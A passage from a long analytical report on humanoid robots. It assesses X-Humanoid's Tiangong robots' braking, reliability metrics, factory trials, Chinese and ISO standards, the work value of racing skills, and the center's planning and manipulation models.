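Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. The formula above gives some idea of what each change would achieve.

A lighter robot would do less damage. At 55 kg, Ultra would have about 7,900 joules of kinetic energy at top speed instead of 10,800, and its joints would need less force to slow it. But the balance limit doesn't depend on mass, so with the same shape and stance, the robot would still need 44 metres to stop. Stronger motors wouldn't shorten that distance, because the same limit restricts how hard the robot can brake.

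Ultra could brake harder by changing its posture. If it lowered its centre of mass to 0.7 metres above the ground and put its feet 0.5 metres ahead, it could slow by 7 metres per second every second and stop from top speed in about 21 metres. Its soles would need a friction coefficient of at least 0.7 to grip the ground, and its bent legs would have to take heavy loads. Guo may have meant this kind of posture or one that protects the robot when it falls, which is unclear from the interview.

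A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second needs about 30 centimetres to stop even in the first, more upright stance, so braking distance matters far less for most indoor jobs than it did at the Games. It would matter if Ultra had to hurry through a disaster site, as Guo imagines. Ultra would then also need to detect obstacles and decide to slow down. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told AsiaOne that she had not yet seen the robots do this, and none of Guo's three remedies would give them that ability.

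## How reliable must a humanoid robot be to do useful work?

Engineers can measure both parts of Guo's aim, reliability and usability. For reliability, they track how often a robot breaks down, how long repairs take, how often it fails at its task and how often a person has to step in. For usability, they track how long the robot takes to set up, how long it runs on a charge, how fast it works compared with a person and how much skill its operator needs.

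How reliable a robot must be depends on the job. A robot that fumbles a shirt every ten minutes may be useful if a worker beside it can fix the mistake in seconds. The same failure rate would make it useless inside an electrical substation, where the point of sending a robot is to keep people out.

### Breakdowns and repairs

The usual measure of how often a machine breaks down is its mean time between failures (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If failures come at random and at a constant rate, the chance of working for a time t without one is

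P = exp(−t/MTBF)

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours has about a 92 per cent chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without breaking down. But if it worked one shift a day, five days a week, it would break down about every two and a half weeks. A warehouse with 20 of these robots on that schedule would have about eight breakdowns a week.

Repair time matters as much. Availability, the share of time in which the robot is fit to work, is

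A = MTBF/(MTBF + repair time)

| MTBF | Chance of finishing an eight-hour shift | Availability if repairs take 1 hour | Availability if repairs take 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 45% | 91% | 29% |
| 100 hours | 92% | 99% | 81% |
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 99.9% | 98% |

The last two columns assume the owner wants the robot to run 24 hours a day. With a technician and spare parts on site, an owner could accept an MTBF of 100 hours. If the robot had to go back to its maker for a week after each failure, its availability would fall to 37 per cent.

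The constant failure rate is a simplification. New machines often fail early because of bad parts or faulty assembly, then fail less often, then fail more often again as parts wear out or crack from repeated small loads. A robot's reliability in its first month is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in its second year.

### Mistakes during the task

A robot can fail to pick up a box even when all its hardware is working. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step job therefore succeeds about 60 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

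The formula applies only if one mistake ruins the job, but people often drop things and pick them up again. If the robot noticed every failed step and tried once more with the same 99 per cent chance of success, it would complete the 50-step job 99.5 per cent of the time. Noticing mistakes can therefore improve reliability more than extra precision, unless the cause of the first failure, such as glare from a metal part, also spoils the second attempt.

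How often a robot needs somebody's help matters most to the customer. In June 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a national drive to train humanoids in real workplaces. Their planning form includes a sample job, meant only to show applicants how to fill it in, in which a robot plugs test connectors into battery packs. The robot must succeed at least 99 per cent of the time and take no more than 15 seconds per cycle. A robot that just met both figures would fail 2.4 times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

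If each failure took a minute to fix, one worker could in theory look after 25 such robots. But the connectors in this job carry several hundred volts and can spark, so each time a worker steps in, the factory loses some of the safety it bought the robot to provide.

### Speed, charging and set-up

UBTech, a large shareholder in the center, makes the Walker S2 humanoid. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that the robots were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). The figure is credible because a company that sells robots has little reason to understate their productivity. UBTech is aiming for 80 per cent by 2027, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

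A slow robot can make up for some of this by working longer. At half a worker's speed, it needs 16 hours to do an eight-hour shift's work. At 30 per cent, it would need almost 27 hours, so it could not finish within a day. Working long hours also depends on the battery. The *Walker S2* page on humanoid.guide, a product database, lists a running time of two hours per charge but marks the figure as unverified. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, so it loses less time than a robot that has to stand at a charger.

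Speed also affects what a robot is worth. MERICS's *Embodied AI* cites an estimate by Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes commercially viable in China at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker earning 80,000 yuan a year. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The estimate appears to assume that one robot replaces one worker, so a robot that works the same hours at half the speed would be worth only 80,000 yuan, before the owner pays for electricity, repairs or supervision.

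Set-up takes time too. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* quotes Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, as saying that the company's first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks. A factory that makes the same tablet computer for a year can tolerate a delay like that, but it would be a bigger problem for one that makes many products in small batches, where ordinary automation struggles and a flexible robot should have the most to offer.

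Teaching a robot a new task also takes skill. Reuters visited a UBTech training center in Liuzhou, southern China, for an investigation published by SigmaLive as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. Trainers there wear headsets and steer robots through tasks to record data. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Operating a robot that has already learned its task should be much easier, but a customer that often changes tasks will need its own trainers or regular help from the maker.

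### A draft test for 1,000 hours

Chinese robot makers have begun to agree on how to measure breakdowns. *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a draft standard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, sets a target of at least 1,000 hours between failures on average, or about six months of single shifts on weekdays. X-Humanoid, UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot, Xiaomi's robot company and others helped draft it. In an explanatory note, the drafters say that no reliability standard for humanoids existed and that they tested the procedure on an AgiBot A2. The association released the draft for comment in August 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

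The drafters' list of typical faults includes tasks that fail because a neural network made a wrong decision, as well as lost balance, jammed joint motors and an emergency-stop button that doesn't work. They weight faults by severity, counting a serious fault as 1, an ordinary one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.2. A fault that endangers people or destroys the robot counts as 10 and ends the test at once.

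The default test is long. The robots under test must run for a combined 1.61 times the minimum acceptable MTBF without a failure that counts against them. For 1,000 hours, that is 1,610 robot-hours, or about 34 days for two robots running day and night. The factor of 1.61 comes from the formula for surviving a shift. A design whose true MTBF was only 1,000 hours would pass with probability

exp(−1.61) ≈ 0.20

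so the customer runs at most a 20 per cent risk of accepting a design that is no better than the minimum. The maker runs a risk too, because a good robot may be unlucky. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, its true MTBF would have to be around 7,200 hours. A maker can choose a longer test that allows one or two failures and is less harsh on good designs.

Makers can also shorten the test by making conditions tougher. Under the draft's heat formula and recommended settings, an hour at 55°C counts as about 12 hours at 25°C. For one common type of gearbox, doubling the torque at the same speed makes each hour count as eight. Heat is a sensible way to test how electronics age, but heating a robot for a week won't show how often it trips over a cable or misjudges a box.

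Hard running has some value as a durability test under the gearbox formula. If sprinting turned Ultra's joints three times as fast as ordinary work does, and with twice the torque, each second of sprinting would count as 24 seconds of ordinary work. The three record runs together would still equal less than 11 minutes of work. The center's many practice runs would add to this total if its engineers kept records of them.

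### What other makers have achieved

PIABOT Robotics reported the best-looking factory result of 2026. The company says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a large Chinese electronics manufacturer, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is one task every 12.6 seconds, fast enough for many production lines.

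A robot can complete a run without errors and still have an error rate above zero. If each task fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,283 successes, p could still be as high as 0.13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about three errors in each such shift. This would still be good enough for many jobs. The trial provides far less information about breakdowns. By the same rule, eight hours without one shows only that the MTBF is probably above 2.7 hours. PIABOT also chose which trial to publicise, and a company that runs several will naturally mention the best.

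On a line that makes car safety equipment, G2 also worked faster than a human, tapping holes in a seat-belt part in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for the worker. Output would rise by 40 per cent if it kept up that pace. UBTech's figure of 30 to 50 per cent is therefore not an upper limit for every machine and task. But conventional automation also does such repetitive work well.

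AgiBot's trial was longer. Eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved materials on a tablet line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang around the clock from 23 to 28 June. Yao said this showed that the robots were doing real production work. The report gives a 100 per cent success rate only for telling good products from bad ones, and does not give the number of stoppages or interventions. Eight robots could work at most 1,152 robot-hours in six days. That is short of the 1,610 hours in the Shanghai draft and, even with no failures, would support an MTBF of only about 380 hours at 95 per cent confidence.

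Aitu, a sewing technology company in Zhejiang, works with fabric, which is harder to handle. It says its robots successfully separate pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time, for one product category and one type of fabric. More than 98 per cent of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. Together these figures suggest that about 95 pieces in 100 go through correctly the first time. A worker nearby could probably handle the rest, but the success rate may drop when the factory switches from cotton to silk. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, acknowledged that adapting to unfamiliar materials is still a key problem.

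In pharmacies, Galbot's wheeled robots take about a minute to pick and prepare a product and succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, the company told Reuters. At that rate, a robot working continuously would fail up to three times an hour. Most of the time it has failed to grasp an item, and it can retry or call for help. Handing over the wrong medicine would be much worse, so a pharmacy should want separate figures for the two kinds of error.

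Success rates fall sharply when the surroundings change. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. For a 50-step task, 56 per cent would correspond to nearly 99 per cent success at each step. The improvement is large, but few households would keep a robot that left almost half its jobs unfinished.

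### Can narrow work pay?

Reuters interviewed 40 people, reviewed nearly 1,000 public tenders, and found reasons to doubt how much of the demand for humanoids is real. Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. UBTech won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned enterprises in the last quarter of 2025. A government may buy robots to support a local industry or collect training data, so these sales are weak evidence that the robots do useful work.

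The data may not pay for itself either. Three employees at the Liuzhou center told Reuters that it had no clear path to profit. One said its robots did simple tasks at 20 per cent of human speed or output, though they might catch up in two to three years. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and its partners found in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) that robot training sites across the country duplicate one another's tasks, produce limited data and lack a lasting business model.

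Demonstrations are poor evidence as well. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," said Tang Wenbin, head of the robotics company Yuanli Lingji. MERICS says that robots in promotional videos usually follow a preset program or a human operator. A factory manager can't learn from such a video how often the robot would need intervention.

Factories can also use conventional robot arms. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association told Reuters that managers judge robots by uptime and reliability, and that arms usually beat humanoids on both. The carmaker Geely tested UBTech's humanoids at its Zeekr plant in Ningbo, but said that arms and automated vehicles still handle all the key tasks on the active assembly line. On 3 December, Yang and Kong (阳 and 孔) (2026) reported in *从“做出来”到“用起来”* that many factories were still cautious because most training data comes from laboratory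 demonstrations, which do not match what a factory needs.

Lou replies that a robot can recover its cost doing one narrow job. Aitu estimates that its robot would do so in about 18 months. At the wage in the Guotai estimate, one worker earns 120,000 yuan in that time, so the robot must cost much less than the average humanoid or replace more than one worker, perhaps by running for two shifts. Lou also says that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. Where a factory can't fill a job, even a slow robot may be better than leaving the job unfilled.

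Dangerous work may offer a better return. State Grid, the Chinese power utility, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for maintenance and inspection. State media say each unit would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs, which would pay for a typical Chinese humanoid in about a year. But those savings are roughly six to ten times the annual wage in the Guotai estimate. To save that much, each machine would have to replace several workers or some very well-paid ones, and nothing in the published results suggests that a humanoid can do that yet.

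Lou's argument is convincing for narrow jobs but weaker as a case for legs. Galbot's robot rolls between its shelves, and separating fabric at a sewing machine requires no walking. Substations are a better case for legs, since wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 per cent of their inspection points, according to Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*. A robot dog might suit some of those points, but a humanoid that could reach them and work there safely would have an advantage over both Tianyi and a fixed arm.

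### The target of 10,000 robots

In its June notice, the government aims for more than 100 valuable uses and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026). Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes a stronger goal of more than 10,000 humanoids at work. Xinhua's wording is closer to the notice, and China could meet that version of the goal with far fewer than 10,000 robots in regular use.

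The drive covers ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, as well as some companies owned by the central government. The ministry's explanation, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), describes the aim as moving robots from "usable" to "good to use", an aim close to Guo's. The notice also encourages leasing, insurance and payment by results. Payment by results could greatly improve reliability, because a maker that earns nothing while its robot is broken has good reason to prevent breakdowns.

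Keeping humanoid robots at work is harder than building enough of them. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, and a ministry official said in July that it expected to build more than 100,000 in 2026. If 10,000 robots each worked eight hours a day with an MTBF of 100 hours, there would be 800 breakdowns a day. At the Shanghai draft's 1,000 hours, there would still be 80 a day.

### Standards for performance and safety

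China's national standards for humanoid robots are at an early stage. In April 2025 the authorities approved work on the first of them, with X-Humanoid as a major contributor (Beijing government, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025). A framework for the whole industry followed in February 2026 (Xinhua, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*, 2026). The ministry then proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028 and invited comments until 23 September (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

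eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026) lists testing and reliability among the subjects. Common tests would help buyers because the factory results above come from the makers, each of which chose its own task and measure. Independent testing has begun elsewhere. In May 2026 the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2026) announced a benchmark that lets manufacturers and users have a third party assess a humanoid's energy efficiency, data security and suitability for clean rooms, among other things.

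Safety needs its own standard because a reliable robot can still hurt someone, and a two-legged one may fall when its power goes off. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 a committee draft was out for consultation, so the requirements could still change. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. If the group keeps to that timetable, the standard will be ready around the middle of 2028. A second part will cover installing such robots in a workplace.

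The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid guiding visitors or serving customers would need to follow other rules. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, which could include some of the semi-automated robots that Guo expects to see first.

The draft also excludes several hazards of dangerous work, including explosive atmospheres, radiation, extreme climates and underground sites. A maker that sells robots for "3D" work, as the center does, may therefore have to prove their safety under additional standards in the places where customers most want to replace people. Tianyi probably falls outside the draft altogether because it stays upright without power.

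## What does learning to run contribute to other work?

Guo argues for racing because running and jumping develop two skills a humanoid needs in everyday life. He told Beijing News in August that running develops general mobility, the ability to go anywhere a person can, and that jumping develops whole-body imitation, the ability to make any movement a person can. In September, Baptista likewise said that running helps a robot cope with different terrain.

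Ultra ran on a flat, prepared track, but going where people go also requires a robot to see a kerb or a wet patch and adjust its steps. According to Huanqiu's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军* (2025), a member of Unitree's racing team told reporters in August 2025 that making a robot run fast or far was not hard, and that slippery floors, gravel and obstacles also tested movement.

Imitation has a similar limit. A robot that can copy the arm movement for opening a door still has to notice when the door sticks. Zhang Shanghang (仉尚航), a computer scientist at Peking University, said in Beijing News's *机器人赛场炫技 练的都是真本事* (2026) that robots dance and do martial arts fluently but lack perception and understanding of the things around them.

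Guo partly agrees, telling the newspaper that the skill Omni showed on the obstacle course, moving according to what it perceives, is closer to everyday needs. The version of Omni on sale can walk and run but has little need for racing speed, and the center prioritizes reliability, stability and natural movement.

### What a working robot could inherit

The most obvious contribution is stronger joints. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Halving the torque therefore cuts that heat to about a quarter, so a joint built for sprinting should stay much cooler when the robot walks with a box. But strong joints are usually heavier and more expensive. Wang Haihua told Beijing Youth Daily that the center's joints suit both fast running and dexterous work, but he didn't say whether Tiangong 3.0 uses the same ones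 as Ultra.

Better cooling would help too. A photograph in China Youth Daily's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会闭幕* (2026) shows a team, not named in the caption, cooling its robot with a spray during one of the work contests. A robot on an eight-hour shift can't depend on someone to do this.

Balance is useful at any speed. Guo said his team trains robots to adjust their posture to their surroundings, recover from disturbances and get up quickly after a fall (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*).

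The training method transfers to other tasks better than the policy it produces. In the obstacle race, Omni didn't hold its arms in the odd position it had used in the flat 400 metres the day before. Guo explained to Beijing News that his team had trained two policies in the same reinforcement-learning framework, one for speed, cornering and low energy use, and the other for stability and quick changes of foothold.

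A warehouse robot would need a third policy, and its owner could not accept the racing team's crashes and overnight repairs.

### Obstacles and handovers

The Games give a rough idea of how much speed is left when a race asks for more than running.

| Race | What the robots had to do | Winning time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, Ultra | Run straight | 8.64 s | 11.57 m/s |
| 400 m, Omni | Run round bends | 45.66 s | 8.76 m/s |
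| 4 × 100 m relay, Tiangong team | Hand over to a teammate | 2 min 20.79 s | 2.84 m/s |
| 400 m obstacles, Omni | Pass poles, tyres and other obstacles | 4 min 11.44 s | 1.59 m/s |

Omni averaged about a brisk walking pace on the obstacle course, less than a fifth of its speed in the flat race. That is fast enough for most jobs, and finishing the course is better evidence of general mobility than sprinting is. But the rules let operators help in the obstacle races, so Omni may not have finished without help.

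The relay result is more surprising. Four separate sprints at the pace of the 100-metre final would take 35 seconds, but the winners took four times as long, and Beijing Youth Daily reports that they were one of the few teams to finish. There was no baton, and two robots only had to overlap within a 30-metre zone to complete a handover. Even this little coordination between machines added far more time than better motors could have saved.

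### The climb to the 17th floor

Guo's best example of general mobility is an internal test this year in which Omni climbed from the first floor of the center's headquarters to the 17th, presumably by the stairs. Baptista doesn't say how long the climb took, how many attempts the robot made, how often it fell or whether anybody steered it. He also doesn't say whether it carried a load or walked back down.

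Those details matter because each step on a staircase is a chance to fall. At about 22 steps per storey, 16 storeys make roughly 350 steps. A robot that places its foot correctly 99 per cent of the time would have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching the top without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would be 70 per cent. Omni's footing on those stairs was probably more than 99 per cent reliable if it climbed them cleanly at the first attempt, but the climb is much less impressive if it needed a dozen attempts.

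The steps in one stairwell are also nearly identical, so the test covers only one kind of terrain that Ultra's races left out. It also used a different robot.

### Ultra's five tasks

On the last day of the Games, Ultra itself competed in a new event that was closer to work. The five tasks were running, carrying a heavy object, passing an object, grasping a target and getting around obstacles. A joint team from Peking University and the center won in 7 minutes 38 seconds with the robot fully autonomous, according to Zhang Ling (张玲) of Shenzhen News. Ultra can run 400 metres in under 40 seconds, so it probably spent most of the time on the other four tasks.

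The five-task contest is the strongest evidence that the record-setting design can do more than run, since the same kind of body had to do all five tasks in succession. Zhang Ling writes that the team won by a huge margin, but she doesn't give its rivals' times, the weight of the load, the length of the course or the number of attempts allowed. UBTech supplied the pictures and video for her story and, as a large shareholder in the center, had an interest in a flattering account.

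It is also unclear how much of the winning program came from the sprinting program. Two days earlier, Beijing News had listed Tiangong 3.0, not Ultra, as the center's robot for the event. The center may have changed its plan, or its partner teams may have chosen different robots. If the Peking University team could pick whichever Tiangong it preferred, that would suggest the center's software moves fairly easily between the robots, but nobody involved has described the choice.

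### Factory, shop and emergency contests

The Games had 21 contests based on jobs. In the factory contest, robots moved and sorted parts for an engine's cylinder head and inserted its valves. In the shop contest, they picked orders, filled shelves and put misplaced goods back. In the emergency contest, they had 30 minutes to clear obstacles, open a window and string up a cordon, a student competitor told Beijing Daily in *北京高校代表队摘金夺银* (2026).

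Robots under remote control received only half the score given for autonomous work, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). One of the center's joint teams, with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, used remote control despite this penalty in the contests for robot hands, which included picking up beans with tweezers and weighing powder. Its captain said the team did so to collect data for training a network to do the tasks autonomously. This was sensible preparation for later work, but the team's scores reflect its operators' skill as well as the robot's.

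UBTech credits the center with 15 gold medals and first place overall. That total doesn't show how the center's robots placed in the factory, shop and emergency contests. The first-place ranking is also open to dispute, because Kuai Keji's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会奖牌榜出炉！* (2026) gives AgiBot 18 golds when all its teams are counted together.

AgiBot did especially well in the practical contests. Its G2 robot won six of the 12 golds in the work events, and its hands won seven of the eight in the hand events, according to Jinyang's *奖牌榜出炉！* (2026). The eighth seems to have gone to the hand maker LinkerBot, which won the power-tool contest by fitting 18 screws in five minutes. The center had entered Tianyi in the hand contests, so it apparently won no gold there.

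The company with the fastest running robots therefore did not have the robots that were best at handling objects. This doesn't refute Guo, because the center mostly sent Tianyi, which can't run, to the indoor contests. But faster running probably wouldn't have helped a robot weigh powder.

Liu Weiliang, a Beijing city official, told Xinhua in *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) that each task completed in these contests was effectively a trial run in a real setting, and that performance in the arena was itself evidence of commercial viability. The tasks are closer to paid work than a sprint is, but by the rule of three, 30 minutes without a breakdown shows only that a robot's mean time between failures is probably above ten minutes. In the same article, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says that success rates near 100 per cent in controlled settings can drop sharply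 when the object or the surroundings change.

### Walking with a load

Carrying is where movement control and handling meet, and it is a fair test of whether an athletic policy helps. Suppose a 73 kg robot, the weight of Tiangong 2.0, holds a 10 kg box with its centre 0.4 metres in front of the robot's own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by

0.4 × 10/(73 + 10) ≈ 0.048 metres

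or nearly 5 centimetres. That is more than the 3 centimetres Fu and colleagues allowed for when they trained Tiangong 3.0 to walk and run. Their policy might still cope with the box, but it would be working outside the conditions it had practised.

*Load-Aware Locomotion Control*, the box-carrying study, uses the same general training recipe the running teams used, so the recipe helps with industrial work. A finished sprinting policy would help much less, because it relies on the robot swinging its arms freely and leaves little torque for an awkward load.

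Weightlifting at the Games supports the same conclusion. A team from the center and a partner university won the class for robots of 40 to 80 kg by lifting 16 kg overhead and holding it for two seconds. Wen Han (文晗), an algorithm engineer on the team, told Beijing News that the hand was the most fragile part under load. The team changed the training function to discourage unusual forces in the arms that could break the hand. Powerful legs don't make the hand less fragile, but steady balance under a heavy load should be useful for unloading goods.

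### Are legs worth having?

Most of the factory and pharmacy jobs described earlier depend on hands and judgement, and wheels are enough for the many done on flat floors. AgiBot's G2, which won half the golds in the work events, has a wheeled base. Organisers also planned a contest only for wheeled humanoids in May 2026, with tasks that involved moving and sorting materials, according to the industry website CNMRA.

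The center's own entries suggest it agrees. It relied on Tianyi for the indoor service and factory contests but entered the two-legged Tiangong 3.0 in the emergency contest, according to Beijing News. A wheeled robot can reach the 17th floor if the lift is working.

Legs justify their added difficulty in places without lifts or level floors. Plausible cases include stairs in a burning building, rubble after an earthquake and the less accessible parts of a substation. CCTV News argues in *机器人运动会多个项目迎来决赛* (2026) that the balance robots practise in fighting matches, where they have to recover from heavy blows, would help them cross uneven ruins. That is reasonable up to a point, but a boxing ring's flat floor has none of the loose debris that moves underfoot in a ruin. Tracked robots and robot dogs are also candidates for this work, so a humanoid needs another advantage, such as hands at the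 right height for doors and valves.

Omni's smaller size may be an advantage. It weighs 39 kg and crawled on its elbows and legs at the World Robot Conference. Beijing News's *天工机器人家族添丁* (2026) presents it as suited to tight spaces, rescue and help at home. Guo's early plans for small humanoids are more modest, covering commercial services and light industry. He expects Ultra to eventually do outdoor inspection and rescue.

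Ultra's speed would also be most useful in rescue work. Over 200 metres of clear ground, a robot running at 10 metres per second would arrive nearly two minutes before one walking at 1.5 metres per second. That could matter a great deal at a chemical leak, provided the robot could stop on arrival and its hands still worked.

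## How do X-Humanoid's robots decide what to do and handle objects?

To put a box on a shelf, one of the center's robots must find the box and the shelf, break the job into steps, move its arms and stay on its feet. Wise KaiWu, the center's software platform, divides this work among several programs, grouped into a "big brain" and a "small brain." Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) listed the programs after the center showed the platform at an AI conference in July. The big brain consists of a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text) and a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next, often as video). The small brain consists of the vision-language-action model (VLA) XR-1, a whole-body VLA called TG-VLA, and the motion-control programs.

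Gasgoo calls the vision-language model "Tianhu". The center's published model is Pelican-VL, so the name is probably a garbled form of *tihu* (鹈鹕), the Chinese word for pelican. Sources also differ on where the border between the two brains lies. Gasgoo puts XR-1 in the small brain, while Tang Jian put it in the big one when he described what transfers between robots.

### From an instruction to a list of steps

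*Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), the center's technical report on the model, describes how the model runs a robot. Before a job starts, the model receives a list of the robot's functions. It then writes a plan in words and turns each step into a function call. For the box, the calls might be to walk to the table, pick up the box and place it on the middle shelf. Some functions start a VLA, while others start a whole-body controller or a conventional motion planner.

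A motion planner needs coordinates, so the model marks points on the camera images to show where to grasp the box, where to put it and what to avoid. With at least three calibrated cameras, a program can draw a line from each camera through the point marked on its image. The lines meet at the target's position in three dimensions.

In one demonstration, the model ran a light-bulb inspection line. A wheeled humanoid checked an electrical cabinet and switched on the power, another robot carried boxes of bulbs, and a two-armed station tested and sorted the bulbs. In a home, a robot followed a single instruction to put shoes on a rack, rubbish in a bin and dirty clothes in a washing machine. These runs show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

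The center built Pelican-VL from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and released versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Training alternated between two phases. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the model tried each problem several times and a set of rules scored its answers. The engineers defined a problem's difficulty as

D = 1 − success rate

and carried the hardest problems into a second phase, in which the model learned from correct answers. They added related examples and some general material so that it would not forget its older skills. The two phases used about 1.8 million examples, drawn from a pool of 231 million images and 29,000 hours of video.

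On 12 tests of visual and physical reasoning, the larger model averaged 63.8, compared with 53.0 for the Qwen model it started from and 61.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gains were uneven. On Where2Place, which tests whether a model can point to the right spot to put something, the score rose from 38.1 to 64.0. On ERQA, which tests reasoning about robot tasks, the score fell from 43.8 to 43.0, while GPT-5 scored 60.0.

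These tests also measure little planning. When the center sorted 27,667 questions from ten public datasets by the skill they required, only 3.3 per cent concerned decisions and planning. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a general test of turning requests into software calls, tests planning more directly. The center's model scored 46.0 per cent overall and 29.8 per cent in conversations with several turns. It should do better on a robot, which has fewer functions to choose from, but a long job still requires many correct calls in a row.

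In the center's tabletop experiments, the 72-billion-parameter model ran on a cloud server. A robot that depends on one can't get new steps if the connection fails. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 144 gigabytes of memory, so engineers would probably have to compress it or use the smaller version to run a model on the robot's own chip.

### Predicting what will happen

Before the robot touches the box, a world model can generate a video of what a plan would lead to. *WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained on 2 million recordings of 12 robots performing 5,275 tasks. Chi and colleagues argue that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which learn mostly from watching, learn more about how things look than about what makes them move. Robot recordings, by contrast, pair each action with its result.

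In their notation, the model learns a function f that predicts the next state of the scene,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, p_t)

where s_t is the current state, a_t the robot's action and p_t its wider plan. In practice the state is a compressed version of the camera image.

A group of vision-language models checks whether WoW's video is physically plausible. If it isn't, they rewrite the instruction and have WoW generate another. An "inverse dynamics model" then compares the current image with the predicted one and calculates the hand movement that would turn the first into the second. It outputs this movement as seven numbers that the robot can act on.

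Chi and colleagues tested WoW on 606 examples, each with a starting image and an instruction. It scored 96.53 per cent for understanding the instruction and 80.16 per cent for obeying physical laws. Both scores are for videos, so they don't measure how often a robot would complete the job. The researchers found that WoW sometimes generates physically impossible events. If it showed a box resting on the edge of a shelf where a real box would fall, the robot might follow a bad plan. The light-bulb demonstration, as the center describes it, used no world model, so it is unclear how much WoW contributes to a real job.

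### Moving the arms

The best evidence of how well the center's robots handle objects comes from *XR-1* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 14,000 trials on six types of robot. One of Tiangong 2.0's 20 tasks was almost exactly the instruction above. The robot had to take a biscuit box from a basket with its right arm, put it on the table, then use its left arm to place it on the middle shelf of a rack. It succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 51 to 91 per cent.

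Robots are hard to train on one another's recordings because their joints differ. Videos of people are even harder to use because they contain no joint data. XR-1 gets around both problems with a shared set of codes for movement, which it learns in the first of three training stages.

One network looks at two camera images taken some time apart and compresses the change between them into a short summary. Another compresses the robot's joint movements over the same kind of interval. The program replaces each part z of a summary with the nearest entry in a list of 256 codes,

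j = argmin_i ‖z − e_i‖

where e_i is the i-th code in the list and j is the number of the one chosen. A further training term pushes the two networks towards the same codes for the same movement. Lifting a cup should therefore get similar codes whichever robot does it, and a video of a person lifting one can help too.

In the second stage, a larger network learns to predict these codes and the robot's actions from camera images and an instruction. In the third, engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations from the robot it will control. The finished model makes about five predictions a second on a single gaming graphics card, each containing 50 small movements.

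The first stage used about 1.26 million recordings. Most came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories, and nearly 159,000 came from XR-D, which the center mostly recorded itself. Another 69,000 came from *RoboMIND* (2024), an earlier dataset the center helped create, and 59,000 were clips from Ego4D, a public collection of first-person videos.

The first two stages included Tiangong 1.0 but not Tiangong 2.0. For the third stage, Fan and colleagues used about 3,800 demonstrations of the 20 tasks, with between 129 and 291 per task. The table compares XR-1 with π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and with Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

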